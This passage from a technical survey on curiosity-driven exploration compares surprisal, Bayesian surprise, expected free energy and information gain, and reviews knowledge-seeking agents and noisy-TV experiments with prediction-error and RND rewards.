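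*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, compares an agent that stays in the dark with one that watches a screen of white noise. The dark is perfectly predictable and the noise is perfectly unpredictable, but both are boring because the agent has nothing more to learn from either. Schmidhuber therefore rejects surprisal as a definition of surprise. According to Barto and colleagues, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already proposed rewarding curious agents for changes in their beliefs in the 1990s.

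Itti and Baldi also tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts where people look. In an earlier paper, also titled *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, they describe an experiment in which eight people watched clips from a set of 50, with four viewers for each clip. The clips ran for more than 25 minutes in total and showed crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television broadcasts. An eye tracker recorded 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

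Itti and Baldi then computed six maps of every clip. Three used only single frames: the variance of brightness in small patches, the density of edges and the entropy of each patch. The others measured motion, saliency (how much a location stands out as an outlier) and Bayesian surprise. For the surprise map, 72 simulated feature detectors responded to properties such as colour, orientation and motion, and a simple Bayesian model of each patch updated its beliefs as the clip played. Itti and Baldi compared each map's values at the points where people looked with its values at random points. A map scored higher the more these two sets of values diverged.

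Bayesian surprise scored highest, nearly 20 percent above saliency and 60 percent above entropy, which was the best of the single-frame measures. About 72 percent of saccades went to locations more surprising than average. The figure rose to 76 percent for locations that at least two viewers chose, 80 percent for three and 84 percent for all four. Probably fewer than half of randomly chosen locations would be more surprising than average, because high values were confined to a few parts of the screen.

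The experiment is good evidence that changes in an image's statistics attract people's gaze, but weaker evidence that people prefer information to noise. The entropy map measured the variety of pixels within a patch of one frame, not how unpredictable the next frame was, so the 60 percent margin does not compare Bayesian surprise with surprisal under the same model. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that such a comparison needs care, because no experiment can determine which of two measures better explains a response if one always rises with the other. In the coin table above, for example, tails has both the higher surprisal and the higher Bayesian surprise.

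Cases in which the measures disagree are more informative. Itti and Baldi note that a steadily blinking light remains an outlier but is surprising only for a moment, and that a shower of randomly coloured pixels continues to excite the feature detectors but soon stops being surprising. These are properties of their model, however, and the clips were ordinary footage that did not test it with noise. The model also had no information about what viewers knew or wanted. Zarcone and colleagues point out that a viewer's knowledge can change the amount of surprise. Someone who expects CNN and sees the BBC will revise their beliefs, but a viewer who understands no English and regards both as foreign channels will hardly do so.

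### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, combines preferences, noise and information in a single score for plans. The agent has beliefs about hidden states x, which are current conditions that it may not observe directly, and about parameters θ, which are the lasting rules that connect states with observations y. It scores each plan u by its expected free energy, and a lower score is better. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the formula as

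G(u) = E[log q(x | u) / p̂(x)] + E[log 1 / q(y | x, θ)] − E[log q(θ | y, x) / q(θ | x)].

Here q stands for the agent's beliefs, p̂ for the distribution of states it would prefer, and E for an average over everything it expects under the plan. The three terms, in order, are:

- Risk, the divergence of the states the agent expects from the states it prefers.
- Ambiguity, the average entropy of observations for an agent that knows the state and the parameters. This is the expected noise. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives switching on a light in the dark as an example of an action that reduces it.
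- Novelty, the expected information gain about the parameters. Elsewhere in research on exploration, "novelty" usually means how seldom an agent has visited a state.

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) uses the term salience for information about hidden states. For example, someone who lifts the cover off a coin they know is fair gains 1 bit about its state, heads or tails, but learns nothing about its bias. Someone who flips the coin of unknown bias and sees the result gains 0.279 bits about a parameter, and that knowledge applies to every later flip.

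The formula has no separate term for information about states. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) equates minimising ambiguity with maximising this information, but the two can differ. A source can have no ambiguity because it is already completely predictable, in which case it has nothing to teach. Suppose an agent can flip the fair coin, the unknown coin or a coin it knows to be two-headed, and has no preference among them, so that risk is equal for all three and can be left out:

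| Coin | Ambiguity (bits) | Information about the bias | Ambiguity minus information | Score if preferences concern outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.443 | 0.721 |
| Known to be two-headed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that minimises ambiguity minus information gain prefers the unknown coin to the fair one. But it prefers the two-headed coin to both, even though that coin teaches it nothing, so penalising noise is not the same as rewarding learning.

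The last column uses another version of the score, from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, for agents whose preferences concern observations instead of states. It adds ambiguity to the divergence of expected observations from preferred ones:

G(u) ≈ E[log q(y | u) / p̂(y)] + ambiguity = −E[log p̂(y)] − I(Y; x, θ).

The equality follows from the split of predictive entropy. The divergence contains the term −H(Y), which credits a plan with all the entropy of its observations, and adding ambiguity cancels the part due to noise. The plan is then credited only with the mutual information between the observation and everything hidden, which is the sum of the information about states and about parameters. The approximation sign appears because the paper assumes that a further divergence is close to zero when it passes from states to observations.

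If the agent likes heads and tails equally, the preference term is 1 bit for every coin. The unknown coin then has the best score, and the other two tie. More generally, the score reduces to information gain when preferences play no part. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) links this case to Lindley's work on experimental design.

The name "expected free energy" comes from variational free energy, an upper bound on the surprisal of observations the agent has already made. A large change from the agent's prior beliefs is a cost in variational free energy, but an expected change in belief is a benefit in expected free energy, which scores future plans. Papers on active inference sometimes present expected free energy as a consequence of variational free energy. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the theory and found that other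 intrinsic motivations, including one that seeks only knowledge, can replace expected free energy while much of the rest stays the same. On their account, the designer chooses whether the objective credits information and penalizes ambiguity.

How noise is treated also depends on how the agent's model defines states. If the model has a single state called "no signal" that produces random images, the 10 bits in each frame of static are ambiguity, and the frame provides no information about states. If the model instead treats each image as a hidden state that the screen displays faithfully, ambiguity is zero and each frame provides 10 bits of information about states. In both models, static provides no information about parameters.

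## The argument that an information seeker must discount noise

An agent that wants to learn how its surroundings work gains nothing by watching a source it already understands, however random that source is. The argument that it should ignore such a source has four premises:

1. The agent's aim is to learn the generator.
2. It can take only a limited number of steps, so a step spent on one source is lost to the others.
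3. A source whose probabilities the agent already knows has an expected information gain of zero.
4. An agent rewarded for surprisal still earns that source's full entropy, on average, at every step.

The last two premises follow from splitting predictive entropy into an ignorance term and a noise term. When the agent knows the generator, the ignorance term is zero, so the noise term equals the entire predictive entropy.

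A surprisal seeker will stay with a known random source unless it can find one with higher entropy. It might give up a fair coin for a fair die, which yields 2.58 bits per roll instead of 1 per flip, but it would learn no more from the die. An information seeker will leave the coin as soon as it can reach a source it can learn from.

### How much there is to learn

Noise never runs out, but information about a generator does. Suppose the agent considers a finite or countable set of generators. Let w₀(θ) be its prior probability for generator θ, and wₜ(θ) its probability after t observations. The expected information gain at step t is the average of log [wₜ(θ) / wₜ₋₁(θ)], taken over the agent's beliefs about the generator and the observations it would produce. When we add up n steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

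total expected gain = E[log wₙ(θ) / w₀(θ)] ≤ E[log 1 / w₀(θ)] = H(θ).

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. The total therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, no matter what the agent does or for how long. The limit is 10 bits for the viewer of the 1,024 loops and 1 bit for someone with a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed.

This expectation is taken under the agent's own beliefs. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use the same cancellation to limit how much an agent can expect to learn in the true environment. This limit is the prior's entropy divided by the prior probability of the true environment, which is looser but still finite if the prior's entropy is finite. The entropy can be infinite when there are infinitely many hypotheses, so they keep it finite by giving complex environments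 slightly less weight than the usual simplicity-based prior does.

The proof fails for the unknown coin, because its bias is a continuous quantity and a probability density can exceed 1. There is no fixed ceiling in this case, but the total grows very slowly. All the information in n flips lies in the number of heads. Under a flat prior, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so the count has an entropy of log(n + 1). For someone who knew the bias, the count would have a standard deviation of √(nθ(1 − θ)) and, by the normal approximation, an average entropy of about ½ log n + 0.604 bits. The difference is the information about the bias:

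I(θ; n flips) ≈ ½ log n − 0.604 bits.

| Flips | Fair coin: total surprisal (bits) | Unknown coin: expected total surprisal | Part that is information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.4 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 74.9 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 725.7 | 4.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 721,357 | 9.36 |

The agent gains about one more bit of information each time it quadruples its total flips of the unknown coin, but the total surprisal from either coin grows in proportion to the number of flips. After 1,000 flips, information makes up only 0.6 percent of the surprisal from the unknown coin, so a reward for surprisal almost entirely rewards noise, even when the agent started out ignorant.

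How much a distraction reduces learning depends on what else there is to learn. An agent with 100 steps that spends half of them on the fair coin gains about 2.3 bits of information about the unknown coin instead of 2.7. If it had 100 different unknown coins to flip once each, the same distraction would halve its expected gain, from 27.9 bits to 13.9.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

The formal version of the argument grew out of work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher to define its rewards because its only goal is to explore its world fully. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) then designed a version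 for noisy environments.

There are three main knowledge-seeking agents, or KSAs, and they differ only in their utility functions. Here p(y) is again the agent's predictive probability for the outcome y, and the last three columns give the utility each agent expects from one flip:

| Agent | Utility after outcome y | Fair coin | Unknown coin, first flip | Unknown coin, after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
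| Square-KSA | −p(y) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.556 |
| Shannon-KSA | −log p(y) | 1 | 1 | 0.918 |
| KL-KSA | Fall in the entropy of beliefs about the generator | 0 | 0.279 | 0.197 |

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA both prefer outcomes they consider improbable, so after seeing one head they switch to the fair coin, like an agent that maximises total entropy. KL-KSA makes the same choices as BALD on single flips.

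The first two agents do work in deterministic environments, where each hypothesis gives an outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In that case, p(y) is the combined weight of the hypotheses that predicted y, and observing y eliminates the other hypotheses, whose weight was 1 − p(y). Square-KSA's utility is this eliminated weight minus a constant, and Shannon-KSA's utility equals the Bayesian surprise, as on the loop channel.

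Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe an exception. Some computable environments may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than 1. In their example, one action produces an observation only 10 percent of the time, but that observation reveals which of two environments the agent is in. The other action produces an observation half the time, and it is the same in both environments. Shannon-KSA scores the informative action at 0.432 bits and the uninformative one at 0.5, because it counts the chance of no output as information to be gained. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the informative action scores 1 bit and the other scores zero.

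Aslanides sets out Orseau's main theorems. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments, meaning that their expected utility converges to the best achievable in the true environment. KL-KSA has an optimality guarantee in stochastic environments too. Orseau and colleagues prove that it learns to predict the results of even the actions it does not take, and that it does not count noise as information. Their results cover any countable class of environments, under the usual Bayesian assumption that the true environment belongs to the class and has a prior probability above zero.

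KL-KSA also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explained why in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). An agent rewarded for predicting its future correctly might jump into a trap where every action has the same result, since its predictions there would be perfect. An agent rewarded for gaining knowledge gives such a trap no value. Orseau also conceded that the 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and said this could count as a form of self-delusion. Knowledge, in contrast, is hard to fake, because an agent that plants a fact in its environment already knows it and learns nothing by finding it.

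### Noise in a gridworld

Aslanides tested the three agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of them in a web browser. The agents moved through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, sensed only whether adjacent tiles were walls, and planned six steps ahead by simulating possible futures. In the "hooked on noise" experiment, one tile next to the starting point produced random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything else the agent expected to encounter. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored the maze as usual.

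Aslanides built that maze to trap the first two agents. A second experiment is more informative because its noise was an ordinary part of the environment. One tile held a dispenser that paid out 75 percent of the time. In one version, the agents knew the whole maze except for the dispenser's location. In the other, they had separate beliefs about every tile. The table gives the average percentage of reachable tiles that the agents visited in 200 steps, over 50 runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

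| Agent | Separate beliefs about every tile | Only the dispenser's location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 (0.9) | 77.2 (20.6) |
| Square-KSA | 86.9 (7.8) | 66.2 (27.4) |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7 (10.0) | 65.9 (29.6) |

When only the dispenser's location was unknown, an agent that found it had nothing left to learn. The payouts were then the only unpredictable events, so Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stayed at the dispenser. An agent that starts with equal probabilities for all 100 tiles can gain at most 6.64 bits about the location, while a known dispenser yields 0.81 bits of surprisal per step. Nine steps on the dispenser therefore give Shannon-KSA more surprisal than it could get from learning the location.

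After KL-KSA found the dispenser, every action had an expected gain of zero, so it broke ties at random and wandered. Its lead of 11 points in this version came at least partly from that random walk. An information seeker is indifferent to noise, so it leaves a noise source deliberately only if it has something else to learn within its planning horizon.

KL-KSA's lead was clearer when the agents had separate beliefs about every tile, because it then had a reason to keep exploring. But noise doesn't explain all of Shannon-KSA's shortfall. The planning method requires an upper limit on utility, and Shannon-KSA's utility, −log p(y), has none, so Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily. Comparing KL-KSA with Square-KSA is fairer because Square-KSA's utility is bounded.

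In one test, where only the location was unknown, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA collected more reward than a reward-maximising agent. Their attraction to noise helped them because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-maximising agent did so badly.

### Information gain as a guide for reward seekers

AIXI can stop exploring too early, once it judges its current policy good enough. Two agents correct this by using information gain to decide when to explore, and both rely on there being a limited amount of information to gain.

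BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally acts to maximise reward. At each step it also calculates how much information it could expect to gain by exploring. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it explores for a set period and then checks again. The accounting above limits the number of these bursts of exploration. An agent with a prior entropy of 10 bits and a fixed threshold of 0.1 bits, for example, should expect no more than 100 in its lifetime. If the threshold applied to surprisal instead, a single noisy tile could trigger bursts forever.

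In BayesExp, the threshold falls gradually towards zero, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. Leike and Hutter explain that the share of steps it spends exploring still goes to zero, as does its average shortfall in reward, provided the agent does not become far-sighted too quickly as it ages. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) shows that carefully combining a reward-maximising policy with an exploring one can limit how much experience an agent needs, even in the worst case.

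Cohen and colleagues' agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, explores with a probability that depends on what it expects to learn. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to yield as much information as possible. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

min{1 / (m²(m + 1)), ηV},

where V is the expedition's expected information gain and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rare. The second makes exploration fade as there is less to learn.

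If the expected information gain from some expedition kept exceeding a fixed amount, Inq would complete that expedition repeatedly, and its total gain would exceed the finite entropy of its prior. The expected gain from every expedition must therefore fall to zero. By then, Inq can predict the results of any plan of a given length well enough to choose the best. Cohen and colleagues prove that the value of Inq's policy approaches the optimum with probability 1, provided that the true environment is in its model class and that it does not become ever more far-sighted.

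This guarantee applies only to the distant future. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that destroys its own prospects on the first step also satisfies it, because no policy could do better afterwards. In their gridworld tests, Inq did about as well as BayesExp. They observe that good exploration in a gridworld just means visiting new places, so these tests don't show whether information gain is better than counting visits.

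### Recognising noise takes time

The third premise applies only to a source whose probabilities the agent already knows. Suppose a viewer knows that each frame of static is an independent draw from 1,024 images, but considers every possible set of frequencies equally plausible. The first frame then has an expected information gain of 0.61 bits, compared with 0.279 bits for the unknown coin's first flip. After 1,024 frames of evenly distributed static, the next frame still offers about 0.32 bits, and after 2,048 frames about 0.22. An information seeker that always took the larger immediate gain would watch more than a thousand frames before flipping the coin.

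To an observer, this agent would at first seem as drawn to noise as a surprisal seeker. But its reward falls as it learns the frequencies, so it eventually leaves. Researchers who end an experiment too soon could mistake one agent for the other.

An agent that considers every computable environment may never be completely certain that a source is noise. A program could be generating the static with a hidden pattern, or a pattern could begin tomorrow. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Such doubts need not occupy the agent for long. If it is 99.9999 percent sure that a screen shows noise and otherwise suspects one particular pattern, it can expect to gain at most about 0.00002 bits in total by settling the question. A wrong model class is a more serious problem, because the information gain the agent calculates may then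 be a poor estimate of what it could learn.

### Learnable trivia

Information gain excludes noise, but it does not distinguish important facts from trivial ones. Suppose there are a thousand trick coins, each either two-headed or two-tailed, and one coin of unknown bias. Each trick coin offers 1 bit, so an information seeker that takes the largest gain first will flip all thousand before the unknown coin, even if the unknown coin is the only one it will have to bet on.

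Two alternatives take the agent's purpose into account. Prediction-oriented gain measures how much an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about a particular future event. The value of information measures how much it is expected to improve a decision. Suppose the agent will place one bet on a later flip of the unknown coin, winning or losing one unit:

| Observation | Information about the generator (bits) | Information about the unknown coin's next flip | Value for the bet (units) |
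|---|---|---|---|
| A flip of the fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A flip of a trick coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First flip of the unknown coin | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.333 |
| Second flip of the unknown coin | 0.197 | 0.044 | 0 |

The first flip is valuable because the agent learns which side to bet on. The agent also learns something from the second flip, but that flip is worth nothing on its own. If it matches the first, the agent keeps its bet, and if it differs, the agent is back to even odds. The second and third flips together are worth 0.067 units because they can change the majority.

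The gridworld agents also explore without regard to purpose. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes how KL-KSA found the dispenser, ignored its rewards and continued through the maze. After discovering more than 90 percent of the maze, it was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because it kept refining a separate estimate for each tile.

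*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure of exploration that accounts for the structure of rewards. Leike shows that a criterion based on this measure is necessary and sufficient for an agent to learn to act optimally across a class of environments.

Information gain can also fade too early for an agent that wants reward. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that the gain falls as 1/N after N visits, while the possible error in an estimated value falls only as 1/√N. Between 100 and 10,000 evenly split flips of the unknown coin, the uncertainty about its bias shrinks tenfold, from about 0.05 to 0.005, but the expected gain from another flip shrinks a hundredfold. An information bonus may then be too small to make the agent check an option it has wrongly rated as poor.

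The paper concludes that, when the reward function is fixed, information seeking reduces the agent's reward unless the bonus is calibrated to cover this error, and even then it doesn't help. It does help when the reward function adapts. This makes sense because facts that are trivial for one goal may matter for the next, so an agent that does not know its future goals has more reason to learn the whole generator.

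The objection from trivia therefore weakens the first premise, that the agent should want to learn everything about the generator, but it does not support watching noise. The fair coin scores zero in every column of the table, so an agent that adopted either alternative would also ignore it.

### When an agent wants the noise

An agent sometimes cares about an outcome rather than the process that produces it. Someone who has bet on a fair coin wants to see how it lands, and a farmer who knows the local climate perfectly still wants to know whether it rained last night. An agent that discounts noise when it learns must still be able to observe such outcomes when it acts.

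Agents can also use randomness. In a game such as rock paper scissors, an opponent cannot outguess a player who chooses at random. Inq also needs randomness. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can achieve the kind of optimality that Inq does. A random policy can let its probability of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. In both cases the agent uses random choices as a means to another goal, and it has no need to keep observing their source once it has enough of them.

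A designer might want variety for its own sake, as in a program that generates abstract patterns. The first premise would not apply in that case, so rewarding surprisal could be appropriate.

### What "must" means

An agent must discount noise if it wants to learn about the generator, has limited time, has something else it could learn, and has a model good enough to recognise noise. It needs no separate rule for this if it calculates expected information gain correctly, because the calculation gives a known random source a value of zero.

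KL-KSA and Inq average over every environment they consider possible, and no computer can do this for all computable environments, so practical agents need an approximation. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study exploration bonuses designed to reward epistemic uncertainty rather than noise. An approximate bonus discounts noise only to the extent that it falls to zero on a source the agent has finished learning.

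## Prediction-error curiosity and the noisy television experiments

Information gain is hard to calculate for an agent that learns from camera images, so designers of curious agents have often used the agent's prediction error as the reward instead. Such an agent learns a world model and a policy together. The world model, usually a neural network, predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The policy is the rule that selects actions, and it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent acts, compares its prediction with what it observes, and receives the size of the error as intrinsic reward. It then adjusts the world model to reduce similar errors in future.

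Designers reward an agent for prediction error in the hope that it will keep exploring. The agent seeks out situations that its model predicts badly, the model learns from them, the reward there fades, and the agent moves on. This works only if all the errors come from what the model has yet to learn.

### What an error reward pays for

Let y be the next observation, written as a number, let m be its true average given the current situation and action, and let f be the model's prediction. The average squared error splits into chance and ignorance in the same way as the variance of the coin flips did earlier:

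E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + (m − f)²,

or expected reward = noise variance + model error. Training changes only f, so only the second term can fade.

Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. An agent that predicts 1/2 for the fair coin receives a reward of exactly 1/4 on every flip, whichever side lands up. For the unknown coin, the first flip also gives 1/4, averaged over all possible biases, which divides as before into 1/6 for noise and 1/12 for ignorance, here the model error. The model error falls to 0.014 on average after 10 flips and 0.0016 after 100, but the noise still contributes 1/6. An agent that began indifferent between the coins will therefore come to prefer the fair one. If the unknown coin is two-headed, the agent can learn to predict it perfectly, and the reward falls to 1/144 by the eleventh flip.

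*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as surprisal and computes it as a squared error. The two are equivalent, apart from a constant and a scale factor, if the model's predictive distribution is a bell curve of fixed width. An error-seeking agent is therefore similar in practice to the surprisal seekers in the previous section. One difference is that squared error depends on how large the fluctuations are as well as how unpredictable they are. For images, the errors add up over the pixels, so doubling the area of a patch of static doubles the reward, while a coin flip displayed in a single pixel yields very little.

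### Schmidhuber's curious controller

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) introduced a curiosity-driven agent with a world model and a controller. The world model had an extra output that learned to predict the model's own error, and the controller learned action sequences that would activate this output. As the model improved, the controller would become "bored" with familiar situations and turn to ones the model still predicted badly. Schmidhuber (2010) later dated the idea to 1990.

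Schmidhuber soon identified the flaw in rewarding prediction error. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) explains that in a partly random environment, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because it keeps receiving reward there even though the model cannot be expected to improve. He also noted that error alone does not show how hard something will be to learn, so the agent cannot start with the easier parts of its environment. The paper proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead. But improvement proved hard to measure in large neural networks, and researchers returned to error rewards in the 2010s.

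### Predicting only what the agent can affect

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak and colleagues (2017) kept the prediction-error reward but changed what the model had to predict. They imagined an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels will stay curious about the leaves, even though they don't affect it. They wanted the model to represent only what the agent controls or what can affect it, such as another vehicle.

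Their method uses three networks:

- A feature network φ converts each image into a list of 288 numbers.
- An inverse model takes the features of two consecutive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training the feature network and the inverse model together encourages φ to keep whatever helps to identify the action. The leaves do not help.
- A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features.

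The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error,

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(next image) − φ(next image)‖²,

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. The method does not fully match its aim. An approaching vehicle may matter a great deal to the agent without revealing which action the agent took, so the inverse model gives φ no reason to represent it. Burda and colleagues later listed this as a possible weakness.

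Pathak and colleagues tested the method in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, starting about 270 steps away by the best route, and received a task reward only when it succeeded. Without added noise, agents using either pixel errors or feature errors learned the task, while one with no curiosity never did. The researchers then replaced a fixed 40 percent of every image with white noise. The agent using feature errors still scored perfectly, but the one using pixel errors did much worse.

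The noise was present in every image whatever the agent did, so it gave the agent no reason to go to any particular place. It added roughly the same amount to the pixel reward in every room, which probably obscured the difference between familiar and unfamiliar places. Finding the vest also ended the episode, which stopped the reward from the noise. The experiment shows that the features could filter out irrelevant static, but not that they could protect an agent from noise it could seek out.

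Pathak and colleagues also compared their agent with VIME, a method that approximates information gain. On the task without noise, VIME averaged 46 percent and their agent 100 percent. These scores are weak evidence of which reward is better, because the agents used different learning algorithms and the VIME result came from another paper.

### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. In about three-quarters of the Atari games, agents using features from an inverse model still collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent. The researchers did not notice agents getting trapped by noise in these games, so they built an environment to test for it.

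The environment was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. The agent could move forwards, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that were also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel at random.

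The television drastically slowed learning, both for agents with inverse-model features and for agents whose features came from a fixed, randomly initialised network. Some runs did eventually reach the goal consistently, so the television did not always prevent learning, at least for agents that also had a task reward.

The remote control defeats the feature filter because the agent's own action causes the noise, and the filter keeps what the agent can affect, whether or not the agent can learn to predict it. A new picture is the best evidence that the agent has just changed the channel, so the inverse model needs to detect it. Since φ processes each image separately, the inverse model can detect the change only if the features differ from one picture to the next. The features must therefore carry some information about which picture is showing, and the forward model has to predict a picture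 chosen by chance. If there were only two pictures, represented by a feature with the value 0 or 1, each use of the remote control would be a flip of the fair coin and would produce an average squared error of 1/4, however long the agent trained.

Attraction to unpredictable events can occasionally help with a task. OpenAI's post on this research, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, reports that a curious agent played Bowling better than agents trained directly on the game's reward. The researchers think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike.

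### Rewards for novelty

Another way to avoid noise is to stop predicting what will happen next and reward novelty, meaning how seldom the agent has visited a state. A common bonus is 1/√n for a state visited n times. The fair coin has only two states, heads and tails. After 200 flips the agent has visited each about 100 times, so the bonus has fallen to about 0.1 and gives the agent little reason to keep flipping.

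Television static can keep a count-based bonus high. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible images, the bonus takes about 100,000 frames to fall to 0.1. On an ordinary screen, the same frame of static almost never appears twice, so an agent that treats every image as a separate state receives the full bonus indefinitely. If the agent counted its positions in a room instead, the bonus for standing in front of the screen would soon shrink. How well counting resists noise therefore depends on what the designer counts.

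Exact counts are of little use in video games, where most images appear at most once. Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed a substitute called RND in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). A target network with fixed random weights converts each image into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the same image. The reward is the squared difference between their outputs, which should be high for images unlike those the predictor has trained on and low for familiar ones.

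In a simple test, the researchers trained the predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new ones. This answered one worry about the method, that the predictor might learn to copy the target network on every image, which would leave no reward for unfamiliar ones.

RND seemed safe from noise because its prediction problem is deterministic. A forward model has to predict how a coin will land, whereas the RND predictor receives an observation of the landed coin and only has to reproduce the target network's output for heads or tails, which it can soon learn. The predictor can also have the same architecture as the target, so the target function lies within its model class. OpenAI concluded that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

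Burda and colleagues compared RND with a forward model that predicted random features of the next image. They kept the rest of the method the same. The table gives mean scores at the end of training for four Atari games in which rewards are rare:

| Game | RND | Forward-model error | No exploration bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
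| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |

The forward-model agent did almost as well as RND in Venture, but in Montezuma's Revenge it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiments used "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. When the agent stood near the boundary between the rooms, it could not predict whether the next step would take it across. The two rooms look different, so each crossing produced a large error that training could not remove. The agent behaved similarly in Private Eye.

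Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

Later work has questioned whether RND measures novelty. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that RND's reward is a distance between network outputs, not a count, and that it fades at a rate that depends on how the predictor learns. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal find that RND neither measures novelty accurately nor maximises it well, and suggest that its success may have another explanation.

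### Three kinds of noisy television

These experiments involved noise from three sources, which affect an agent in different ways:

| Source of noise | Example | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | White noise over 40 percent of every image | Nothing, or only whether it looks |
| An action | A remote control that selects a random channel | When the noise occurs |
| The execution of actions | Sticky actions in Atari games | Where it is when an action misfires |

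Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that sticky actions are a poor test of curious agents because the randomness does not depend on the agent's policy, so the agent cannot trap itself by choosing to generate noise. Although the policy does not affect how often actions repeat, it can affect how much difference a repeat makes. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge found a place where one repeated step changed the whole screen. A remote control is still a harder test, because the agent can produce noise at any moment without first finding a suitable place.

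RND's supposed immunity to noise also needs testing with many different images. The target network always produces the same output for the same image, but which image appears is still random. If a source keeps producing images unlike any the predictor has seen, the reward may not fade.

### Testing the supposedly immune methods

Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents a remote control in several environments. Their method subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error. They compared it with older rewards, including ensemble disagreement, which rewards an agent when several models' predictions differ.

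The first experiments used MiniGrid, a simple simulated world of rooms and doors, with layouts of four and six rooms. An action that otherwise did nothing filled about half of the next observation with random values. The researchers counted how many different states each agent visited. Agents rewarded for prediction error or by RND explored well without the noise but poorly when the noisy action was available. The ensemble remained effective with the noise.

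The next tests used Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. An extra action replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs from CIFAR-10, and the agents trained only on intrinsic reward. Pixel error, inverse-model features and RND were vulnerable to this trap, and this time so was the ensemble. The researchers suggest that RND and ensembles no longer estimate epistemic uncertainty well when a trap contains many novel states. In Mario, the ensemble performed considerably worse when uniformly random pixels replaced the photographs.

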